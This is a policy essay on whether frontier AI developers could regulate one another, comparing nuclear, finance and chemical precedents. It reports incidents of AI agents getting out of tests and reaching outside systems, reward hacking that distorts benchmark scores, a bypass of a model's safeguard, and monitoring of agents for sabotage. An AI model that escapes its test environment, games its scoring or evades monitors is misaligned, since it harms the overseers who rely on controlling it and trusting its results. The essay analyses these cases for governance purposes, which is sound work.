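Some developers have a more direct stake in one another than reputation, because they do business together. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing, and it told investors that the big cloud providers also compete with it. KSAT reports that Microsoft and Musk's SpaceX are among a small number of customers and distribution channels that bring in much of Anthropic's revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Fable 5 through their cloud services, so they presumably lost some income while it was unavailable. The co-owners of Peach Bottom similarly lost money because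 another company ran the plant badly.

This kind of shared fate is stronger than a common reputation but narrower. It gives Google a financial reason to care about Anthropic's safety that OpenAI doesn't obviously have. It can also work against openness. Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguard, which is probably the closest 2026 came to one developer inspecting another. INPO criticizes plant owners in private and gives them time to respond, but Amazon's finding reached the government, and Anthropic had to switch off its best models three days after release over a flaw it considered minor. Another developer might reasonably decide not to let a competitor's researchers examine its models too closely.

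### Investors and insurers

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion at the end of May, more than OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By late October, after the June shutdown, the July break-in at Hugging Face and the FTC subpoenas, its expected valuation was more than $1 trillion, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. This suggests that the incidents had not seriously damaged investors' view of the industry.

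The comparison of valuations can't rule out a smaller effect. The average accident in Barnett and King's chemical study cost the company responsible about 1.4 percent of its value, which would be about $13.5 billion for a company worth $965 billion. Nobody could detect a loss of that size from two valuations five months apart, when the company was growing quickly and one of the figures was a forecast.

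Barnett and King could isolate the effect of an accident because they had daily share prices. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held during the July–September incidents, so the same method doesn't work for them. Google, Microsoft and Meta had traded shares, but AI models are only part of what they sell, and a small effect would be easy to miss among their other news. The method should become more useful if the leading developers list their shares, because researchers could then see from a single accident whether investors mark down the rest of the industry or move their money to a competitor.

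In other industries, insurers have made every company pay for one company's accident, as they reportedly did with deepwater rigs after the 2010 oil spill. AI developers have much less insurance. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Trout says the insurance products now on sale cover only small and medium accidents, and he wants the law to require cover for catastrophes. Until developers have such cover, insurers can't punish them all by raising its price.

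### When the harm comes from misuse

The cases so far have mostly involved a developer's own product or conduct. Many of the harms people fear from AI would come from somebody else using it, and the shared-fate argument works differently there. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic found in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 targets worldwide and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers were to blame, but Anthropic's safeguards had not stopped them.

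Misuse of one developer's model could make officials more likely to restrict the whole industry. Anthropic says that probably no provider can make a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards. An official who believes this will see little point in distinguishing careful developers from careless ones. Investigators may not know which model an attacker used, and suspicion then falls on every company whose model was capable of the attack. A developer that detects misuse and announces it, as Anthropic did, risks being blamed alone, when it could have shared the blame by staying quiet.

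One developer's precautions also do less to prevent misuse than to prevent accidents, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. Suppose an attacker tries five equally capable models, and each one's safeguards have an independent 90 percent chance of stopping the attack. The attacker then has a 41 percent chance of success (1 − 0.9⁵). That chance falls to 35 percent if one developer improves its safeguards to 99 percent, and to about 5 percent if all five do.

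So the case for common rules is strong when misuse is the main worry, at least among companies that expect to share the blame. But a sixth model with no safeguards would give the attacker what he wanted, whatever the developers of the other five had agreed. Nobody can reliably withdraw a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download, so an industry body would have to worry about developers outside its membership.

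### A year without a disaster

The 2026 evidence suggests that harm spreads from one AI developer to others mainly through government action, since the clearest losses came from official restrictions. There is little sign that customers or investors punished a developer for what happened at another, and some customers had reason to switch from the developer where it happened to a competitor.

This affects how much shared fate is likely to lead companies to police each other. A company that fears officials can try to make its competitors safer, or it can try to get better treatment from the officials. Just over a month after the shutdown, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed Hassabis's proposal for a standards body. TechCentral described the plan as a way to prevent anything so chaotic from happening again. Such a body might well make models safer, but even a company that didn't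 care how its competitors behaved would benefit from predictable approval. The chemical industry's first response to Bhopal also managed outsiders' reactions better than it changed its members' behavior.

The incidents may also have been too small to test Trout's argument, which is about catastrophes. None did nearly as much damage as the destruction of a reactor. Accidents at one chemical company hurt the others' share prices much less before Bhopal than in the years just after it. If AI follows this pattern, a weak market reaction in 2026 is poor evidence of what would happen after a disaster. Nuclear owners also saw little reason to inspect one another before Three Mile Island.

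But if shared fate becomes strong only after a catastrophe, as this defence implies, it can't motivate the policing that would prevent the first one. Developers would have to act on a loss they expect but haven't yet suffered. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that at least one company can imagine such a loss, and Anthropic also told investors that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures.

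The membership of the planned Standards Authority fits a narrower version of shared fate, in which trouble at one leading developer mainly threatens the other leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose releases officials restricted in June, are both founders. Meta, which was still trying to catch up with them, is unlikely to join early. But Google is also a founder and was not part of the June restrictions, and Zuckerberg gives a different reason for staying out, that each company should answer for its own products.

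## Does having only a few developers help or hinder enforcement?

FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, and INPO had 26 in 2010. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would start with three. In the earlier model, firms in even a small industry could want binding rules if they suffered enough from one another's accidents. But an industry body also has to enforce its rules, and having few members probably makes violations easier to catch but harder to punish.

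### The firms at the frontier

Nobody keeps an official list of frontier developers. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns Elon Musk's AI business) in November 2026 to block the development of frontier models.

The Frontier Model Forum's list differs because the Forum also admits companies that run frontier models at scale. In June 2025 its *Membership* page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The two lists together contain seven developers and distributors, all American. The table shows the five that the groups sued, plus Moonshot, one of several Chinese developers close behind them.

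| Developer | Main income apart from AI | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Little or none | Member | Signed | Founder |
| Anthropic | Little or none | Member | Signed | Founder |
| Google | Advertising, cloud computing | Member | Signed | Founder |
| Meta | Advertising | Member | Signed | Unlikely to join early |
| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Rockets, satellite internet | Outside | Signed | Not a founder |
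| Moonshot | Little or none | Outside | Not a signatory | Not a founder |

The same penalty would affect frontier developers very differently because their businesses differ. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI, and that in a recent quarter more than 80 percent of that revenue came from models less than six months old. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $417 billion on chips and servers, which it owes even if business turns bad. Having to withdraw its newest models for a month would be close to a shutdown for Anthropic, but only a nuisance for Google and Meta, which could live on advertising.

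Companies whose only business is AI have the most to lose if the public or Congress turns against the technology. So the companies with the strongest reason to police the industry may also be the ones a penalty would hurt most.

### Why a few firms might be easier to police

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard argument for small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A common good, such as public trust in an industry, benefits every member, including those that contribute nothing. In a large group, each member's share of the benefit is too small to justify contributing, and nobody notices if one member stops. In a small group, a member's share may be large enough that it would provide the whole good alone, and the others soon notice if a member contributes nothing.

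Suppose one careless firm costs its rivals a combined $80 million a year in expected losses, and bringing a case against it costs $10 million. With four rivals, each loses $20 million and would gain by paying for the case alone, but with 99 rivals, each loses about $800,000 and would not.

Frontier developers could easily afford an inspectorate. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so 100 of them would cost about as much as INPO's whole budget in 2010. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $180 million a day. With only five developers to watch, the inspectorate could keep 20 people at each of them all year, whereas INPO sends about 20 people to a site for a few weeks every two years.

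Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, makes a similar argument about supervision. The SEC's commissioners struggle to follow rule changes at many self-regulatory bodies, and the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, so the public and the supervising agency could watch them far more closely. Thomas concedes that having so few members would concentrate power, since each would have great political and cultural influence. He wants independent directors, strong protection for whistleblowers and a supervisor willing to intervene.

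He is probably right about detection, with one reservation. INPO can borrow inspectors from utilities that rarely compete with the plant under inspection, but a five-member body would borrow them from direct competitors. It could hire its own staff, but would then lose some of the up-to-date knowledge that makes peer inspection valuable.

Olson also saw that a small group of competitors can have trouble cooperating. Members of a lobby welcome newcomers, who share the cost without reducing anyone's benefit, but firms in a market would rather have fewer competitors. When firms try to limit competition among themselves, they need nearly everyone to take part, because an outsider could take their customers. Each firm can therefore hold out for better terms. AI safety rules resemble both situations. Every developer benefits if the others are careful, but a rule that delays releases also gives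 an advantage to any developer that refuses it.

### Expelling one of five

If a voluntary body with five members of equal size catches one of them releasing a model without the required tests, expulsion hardly punishes the company. It keeps its models and customers, saves the cost of the tests and no longer has to admit inspectors. The body loses a fifth of its income and can no longer inspect the company most likely to have the next accident, which would still hurt the other four members. In the earlier model with a spillover of 0.5, four firms bound by the rules only broke even, so the expulsion could also cause the body to collapse.

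If the law makes membership a condition of doing business, expulsion closes the company, and the four survivors can divide its customers. Each could increase its sales by up to a quarter, compared with about 1 percent for each survivor in an industry of 100. Suppose each company sells $20 billion a year at a 10 percent profit. Each survivor could then gain up to $500 million a year in profit from the expelled company's customers. In the same model, an end to that company's carelessness would be worth only about $100 million. Even if the four voted purely on the evidence, nobody could be sure they had, and the expelled company would dispute it in court.

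The real companies' interests are more complicated. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX, and the bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If a body expelled Anthropic, SpaceX might win some of Anthropic's customers but could lose Anthropic as a very large customer. Google would lose as Anthropic's shareholder, supplier and reseller. OpenAI and Meta would have the most to gain. Thomas worries about voting blocs of companies that own shares in one another, and he proposes a majority of independent governors partly to outvote them. If each founder of the planned Standards Authority had one vote, Google and Anthropic could outvote OpenAI.

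Leniency may be the more likely failure, since four companies judging a fifth know they could be next. A large membership doesn't prevent this, as the chemical industry's largely unenforced codes showed. But a small body also has members that politicians would hesitate to lose. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the White House's draft order for an AI regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. Executives who can help stop a new regulator could presumably fight much harder against the closure of their own companies.

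A temporary suspension is a more believable threat. Anthropic got through the 19-day shutdown in June, and thezvi puts its cash at $131 billion by the time of its prospectus, so it could survive a month without its newest products. Thomas suggests that the industry body should order lighter penalties, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, while the supervising agency handles major violations that call for suspensions or large fines. This would take the most suspect decisions away from the rivals who would profit from them. The founders' plan for the Standards Authority doesn't include a supervising agency.

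A company that expects a penalty can also resign from a voluntary body. If one of three founders left, the other two would be bound by rules that a close rival was not. By thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too.

Thomas proposes to deal with the loss of fees by charging computing providers instead of developers. That would spread the cost across everyone who uses AI and give any single developer less control over the budget. It may help less than he expects, because Google and SpaceX both develop AI and rent out computing.

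### Developers outside the body

Even if an industry body disciplined its members perfectly, it would have no power over companies that hadn't joined. Musk's AI business had still not joined the Frontier Model Forum in July 2026, although he has supported a slowdown. 李 reports that the Standards Authority does not expect to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models at first. It could apply its standards to them later if their models crossed a capability threshold that the Authority would define. It is unclear how a voluntary body would apply its standards to a company that had never joined.

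Rules are hardest to enforce on open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone can download a model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of the text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April. Anthropic still had nearly two-thirds of the spending there, so the most valuable work may have stayed with closed models. These figures come from one platform and can't represent the whole market.

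A four-month lag limits what an agreement among the leaders can achieve. Suppose the members hold back a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems, so that software companies can repair their products. If the average lag holds for that skill, the companies have about four months before anyone can download an equally good model. That might be long enough to repair the most widely used software, but a permanent ban among the members would achieve little more than a four-month delay. The lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter than the average.

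An accident with an outsider's model could still harm the members, even though they could not inspect or expel its developer. The Fukushima accident, for example, strengthened opposition to nuclear power in other countries. If a Chinese developer had an accident, Americans might blame that developer alone, but they might also conclude that nobody can control such systems.

Thomas would solve this with a law that binds the businesses offering foreign models in the United States. He doesn't want to admit foreign companies to the industry body, because their staff couldn't get the security clearances for sensitive tests and Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules. Cloud companies and resellers could provide a closed foreign model only if the industry body had certified it. The supervising agency would keep a register of approved open-weight models, and a business that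 used one would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not weakened the safeguards.

He admits that a determined individual could still get a forbidden model, but he expects the law to reach most business use, which he thinks accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. That seems reasonable for accidents, but the law would do much less about misuse, since a criminal has no reason to consult a register. A body without a law behind it couldn't do any of this.

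### The cartel objection

A rule that keeps unsafe models out of the market may also keep out cheap ones. Cohere's Aidan Gomez thinks the largest companies want that to happen. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (13 September 2026), he calls their proposals "a cartel by any other name". He accepts that AI needs guardrails but doesn't want a few dominant companies to set both the technology's pace and its rules.

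Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable credit ratings and recognised three rating agencies, without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European car makers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that modern cars were too complex and safety-critical for manufacturers to give up control over who sold and serviced them.

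The rating agencies are more like the outside auditors that the Standards Authority would certify than like the Authority itself. Their case is still a useful warning, because a government agency created the barrier that protected them. State backing seemed to explain good results in nuclear power, but it can also protect a bad arrangement from competition.

Cohere competes with the companies it criticises, and looser rules might suit it, but Gomez's complaint about who gets a vote is fair. Under Thomas's plan, a Canadian company would have to obey the body's rules in the American market without a vote or a board seat, and companies deploying open-weight models would have no part in governing the body either. Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the expense of complying with safety rules would hardly deter a new entrant. This is convincing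 for a company that trains frontier models, but it doesn't help a smaller business that only wants to use an open one.

American antitrust officials have mostly sided with the critics. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His predecessor Lina Khan and former Justice Department antitrust chief Jonathan Kanter argued that existing law is adequate. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their positions and explains where the legal difficulty begins.

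In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. AI developers could probably also share details of model vulnerabilities, incidents and defences. Agreements about training investment, model capabilities or release dates are legally much riskier, because they limit what customers can buy and when. A joint slowdown carries the most antitrust risk of the proposals, even if each company could lawfully slow down by itself.

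A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one antitrust expert cited the case and doubted that agencies or courts are allowed to weigh safety benefits against lost competition at all.

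Expelling a member also carries legal risk. In a 1985 case about a buying cooperative for stationery shops, the Supreme Court decided that expulsion is not automatically illegal, but it was more suspicious of groups that have market power or control something competitors need. Five companies that together sell most of the best AI models would fit that description much better than the stationers did.

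Most of the experts in the Chamber's survey opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a formal Justice Department letter about a particular plan. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. Le360's view that even a purely private body needs a law therefore looks too strong, at least for one that shares information and writes testing standards.

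The companies also disagree on whether they need a waiver and how broad it should be. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, while Amodei asked for a narrow one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

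Thomas answers the legal objection by arguing that Congress can permit the cooperation, as it did for brokers. FINRA's members agree on standards of conduct without antitrust liability because a statute established the system. A statute would also protect developers from private lawsuits. Mondaq notes that agency guidance, by contrast, binds only the agency's own enforcement, and that courts may treat it as no more than persuasive. Thomas suggests that until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust law.

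FINRA's members received antitrust protection along with a supervisor that can reject or rewrite their rules. The same arrangement for AI developers would address part of Gomez's complaint, since someone other than the largest developers would have the final say. If the three founders of the Standards Authority received an exemption with no agency above them, they could agree on release dates with no competitor or regulator to object.

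## Can an industry body keep rules for systems that change every few months?

Even a body with a legal mandate and a fair voting system would need rules that outlast the models they apply to. INPO's inspectors could return to a nuclear site after two years and find the same reactors. In a recent quarter, Anthropic earned most of its revenue from models less than six months old, so an inspector returning after two years would find that the company had replaced almost all of its products.

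### What inspectors gain from a stable technology

When a technology changes slowly, an industry body can build up a record of failures and keep a standard long enough to apply it to everyone. Its inspectors learn what good practice looks like, and its members can recognise a serious lapse. AI lacks these advantages to varying degrees.

The record of failures is short but already useful. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes several incidents from 2026 in which AI agents got out of a test. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics site, and Anthropic's systems reached other organisations' computers after a configuration error gave them internet access. All of this happened before the systems reached customers, and the risk depended on the agents' passwords, tools and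 network access as well as on the models. Badly configured tests are a familiar kind of mistake, so developers can learn from each other's errors even if their models differ. But precautions that work for one model may fail against a more capable one.

Standards based on test scores have lasted much less well. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes each model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes about half the time. Length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To find a model's limit, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but none of its roughly 230 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours.

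A separate set of 37 tests measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached the top of 4 of them, and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored at least 98 percent on 10. The researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that the time horizon for this kind of task would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for Astra is already 15 to 40 minutes.

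Tests can also be wrong from the start. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which models repair real software. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 percent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, making models look worse than they were. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training, which made them look better. OpenAI competes on such tests, so it has an interest in which ones people use, but it is hard to see how anyone could have fairly enforced a rule based on this one.

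It is also unclear what an inspector should know. The three specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations say that "there is no settled science of frontier assessment" and that test results carry uncertainty that nobody reports. They expect the scarcest resource to be people who can test frontier models properly, because most of that expertise is now in private companies. The pool seems to be small. 李 reports that the planned Standards Authority's possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and also advises the government's testing centre, CAISI. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

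Any engineer could see that sleeping operators were a scandal, but a test score is rarely so easy to judge. METR (2026) warned that its time-horizon result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it evaluated in June, depended heavily on how it chose to detect and treat "reward hacks", in which a model games the scoring. METR usually looks for these hacks, and human reviewers decide how to re-score them. Two honest reviewers could therefore give the same model quite different scores, and competitors voting on a penalty would have a reason to prefer one score to the other.

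### An eight-hour limit in 2026

Suppose an industry body had adopted a rule at the end of January 2026 that any model with a METR time horizon above eight hours must pass extra safety tests to stay on the market. The threshold would have looked sensible, because eight hours is a working day and the best model in the figures METR (2026) published that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

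| 2026 | What METR published | Effect of the eight-hour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Best model at 5 hours 20 minutes | Covers no model |
| 20 February | Adds Claude Opus 4.6, later put at 11 hours 59 minutes | Covers Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could dispute it |
| 8 May | Adds Claude Mythos Preview and the warning about figures above 16 hours | Covers Mythos Preview, without a reliable figure |
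| June | Says the GPT-5.6 Sol result depends heavily on its own choices | Unclear |
| August | Has no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5 | Nobody can apply it to these models |

Anthropic would have had good grounds for a dispute in the spring. In March METR (2026) examined how much its figures depend on its methods, having just corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. About 15 percent of its tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is under the limit. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changes the figure by only 5 to 10 percent. METR thought Opus 4.6's high scores on the public tasks were probably legitimate, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them. But METR accepted that using only private tasks would have been a reasonable choice.

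METR's curve-fitting could also have caused a dispute. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A company could therefore have moved closer to complying with a cap on the horizon by making its model more reliable on easy tasks.

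The statistical uncertainty was even wider, with METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 running from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The newsletter quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR is open about these problems, and the eight-hour rule is hypothetical. But a real rule with a penalty would give companies' lawyers a reason to use every one of these problems.

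The body could have raised the limit to 16 hours in April to keep up. It could not sensibly have raised the limit again in July, because METR had no reliable way to measure longer horizons. It could also have set the limit relative to the best existing model, but METR (2026) had said in January that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

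A limit on training computation is much easier to measure. A threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure in a since-revoked US executive order, will mean the same in ten years. But *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) argues that such a threshold is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers now gain capability after training, by letting a model compute for longer on each question or giving it tools. In the paper's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts.

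Rules about companies may last longer than rules about models. Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill based on a framework it published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework applies to a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Accountants can check a company's revenue and budget, and a new model doesn't make the thresholds obsolete. An industry body could use such thresholds to decide who has to join, but not whether a particular model is safe to release.

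### The case for a fast rulebook

Thomas argues for an SRO mainly because it would stop competing labs from undercutting one another on safety, but he also thinks the pace of change is a reason to have one. He says a framework written for GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4, and Congress can't rewrite a law for every generation of models. FINRA can change its rules much faster. Minor changes take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major revisions need approval first, which often takes a few months. Thomas would treat new benchmarks and adjustments to testing procedures as minor changes. Under his proposal, Congress would only have to create the institution, and people who understand the technology would work out the details.

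Another supporter, Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, argues in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that AI develops on a different timescale from federal rulemaking. He gives the example of Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026. Hassabis gives the most specific timetable in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. His standards body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and replace those that models had mastered. It would consult the labs on the tests at first, but would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

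If Congress had written the eight-hour limit into a statute in January, it would probably still have been in force in the autumn. An industry body could have raised the limit in April and dropped it in May. Its technical committees would also have included developers' own staff, who would probably have seen the problem coming before METR's public notice.

However, an SRO may lose some of its speed if it gains coercive powers. The Cato Institute essay explains that Congress can't give a private body such powers without close government supervision, which brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The essay suggests updating technical standards continuously and saving the slow procedures for decisions that keep a model off the market. That seems workable, since few updates to a test would need as much scrutiny as a ban. Congress could also set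 deadlines for reviews and let a company keep selling a model under temporary safeguards while it appeals.

Governments can delegate technical details without creating an SRO. In November 2026 Australia announced a new public regulator for frontier AI, which would work with the country's AI Safety Institute. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that companies would have to respond to updated standards as the technology changes, and would face "significant penalties" if they broke the rules. The government has not published draft legislation, so it is too early to say how fast the regulator would be. Thomas's strongest comparison is with legislatures and courts. An SRO would have less of an advantage over an agency that can update its own standards, and what remains may be the higher pay it can offer.

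### Changing a rule and checking it

Updating rules quickly solves only part of the problem, because the body still has to find out whether companies comply. By May, nobody could reliably measure the strongest models against the eight-hour limit, and a quicker amendment would not have produced a better test.

New tests take time to build. In January METR increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and by May the set was too easy. To measure a time horizon of 40 hours, it might need 20 tasks of about 80 hours each. Having three people attempt each task to establish how long it takes would require 4,800 hours of skilled work. Frontier developers could easily pay for that, but each attempt would still take somebody two working weeks, and some attempts would fail. METR then needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it warns that limited capacity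 may lead it to skip some releases.

Frequent changes to tests also make past results harder to compare with new ones, which makes inspection less useful. When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent although the model had not changed. A body that changed its tests every quarter could still tell whether a company had improved, but only after the extra work of rerunning old models on the new tests.

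Penalties might also come too late. If an AI developer had the same rights of appeal as a FINRA member, it might replace the model before the case ended. The penalty would therefore have to fall on the company, since suspending an obsolete model would have little effect on it.

Thomas partly concedes that verification is a problem when he criticises a rival proposal for "regulatory markets", in which private auditors would hold developers to results set by a government-organised group of experts. He says the experts would have to develop and run their own tests to know whether the auditors' results were valid. He suggests either letting the SRO do the audits itself or giving auditors rules about process, which are easier to verify. The first option moves the testing problem to the SRO, so the second matters more here.

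### Rules about how a company works

A process rule governs how a company works rather than what result its model must achieve. It might require a minimum period of testing before each release, or a report within a few days of any incident. Hassabis's list of good practices includes vetting key staff and maintaining strong internal cybersecurity. Such rules can stay in force through many generations of models.

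Thomas's account of cybersecurity insurance gives a reason to take long-established precautions seriously. After decades of failure, insurers have recently reduced their customers' risks, mostly by getting them to use established measures such as installing software updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login. These measures have remained useful even though attacks change quickly. Thomas draws a less hopeful lesson, that insurers can eliminate the worst practices but frontier AI needs the best ones. Even if that is true, ordinary precautions can still matter for frontier AI, since several of the 2026 incidents were failures of such precautions.

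A company can follow every step of a process rule and still release a dangerous model. Chemical companies that adopted their industry's codes and assessed themselves cut emissions no faster than other companies. To enforce a process rule, an outsider must see the company's records and judge the quality of its work, and the company must lose something if the work is bad. INPO relied on experienced inspectors to make that judgement. AI has few such people, although it is probably easier to find someone who can recognise a badly isolated computer network than someone who can measure a new model's abilities.

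The White House Accord will test a weak version of this approach. According to Reuters, the signatories agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Failures of this kind occurred repeatedly in 2026. But because each company hires its own auditor, one auditor could approve what another would reject. The Standards Authority's planned qualifications for auditors might reduce these differences if the auditors also worked to a common standard.

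### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Britain has required them from offshore oil operators since the Piper Alpha disaster. An AI developer that wanted its agents to work unsupervised on its internal systems might claim that they can't do serious harm unnoticed, because they have no access to certain files and a monitoring program checks everything they do. As evidence, it could show how many planted attempts at sabotage the monitor had caught. A reviewer would then look for the weakest step in the argument. When a new model replaced the old one, the developer would have to repeat the trials and revise the argument, but the reviewer could check it in the same way.

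METR already does something similar. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on judging whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and METR has reviewed developers' own risk assessments.

Safety cases also put the burden of proof on the company, which matters a lot when measurements are poor. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so an industry body could not prove that the model was above the eight-hour limit, and Anthropic could not prove that it was below. Anthropic could therefore sell the model freely if the industry body had the burden of proof, but would have to do the extra tests if the burden were its own. This burden makes safety cases expensive, and a company will resist them if it suspects that its competitors face an easier reviewer.

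Google DeepMind (2025) adopted a version of the idea in its Frontier Safety Framework. Before a general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities, the company prepares a safety case, and one of its own governance bodies decides whether to approve it. This is useful, but Google both writes and judges the argument. An enforceable version would need an independent reviewer who could reject a case and stop the release. It would also need some agreement on what counts as sufficient evidence, or the reviewer might accept a well-written argument from a company that knows far more about the system. DeepMind says choosing the right capability thresholds and safeguards will need input from governments and the wider public.

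### Evaluators who stay

A certificate goes out of date as systems change, but continuous access for outside evaluators would help. Evaluators who worked inside a company all year would see changes between releases and could watch the internal tests in which many of the 2026 incidents began. They would also learn what good practice looks like, so an industry body might eventually recruit inspectors from among them.

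Evaluators now work on much weaker terms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, companies choose whether to grant access, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. For the June evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol, a version it called "railfree", and the model's raw reasoning, but its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Anthropic's promise of permanent access goes further, but the company has withdrawn an earlier pledge to pause development and could withdraw this one.

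Technical tools don't remove the need for an enforceable right of access, because evaluators need access most when a company has stopped cooperating. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. But he found them ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the users are not especially skilled.

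Wider access also creates a security problem. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists warn that an evaluation body that could see every leading lab's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It would also have to protect any findings that could help an attacker. FINRA has never faced this problem in its examinations.

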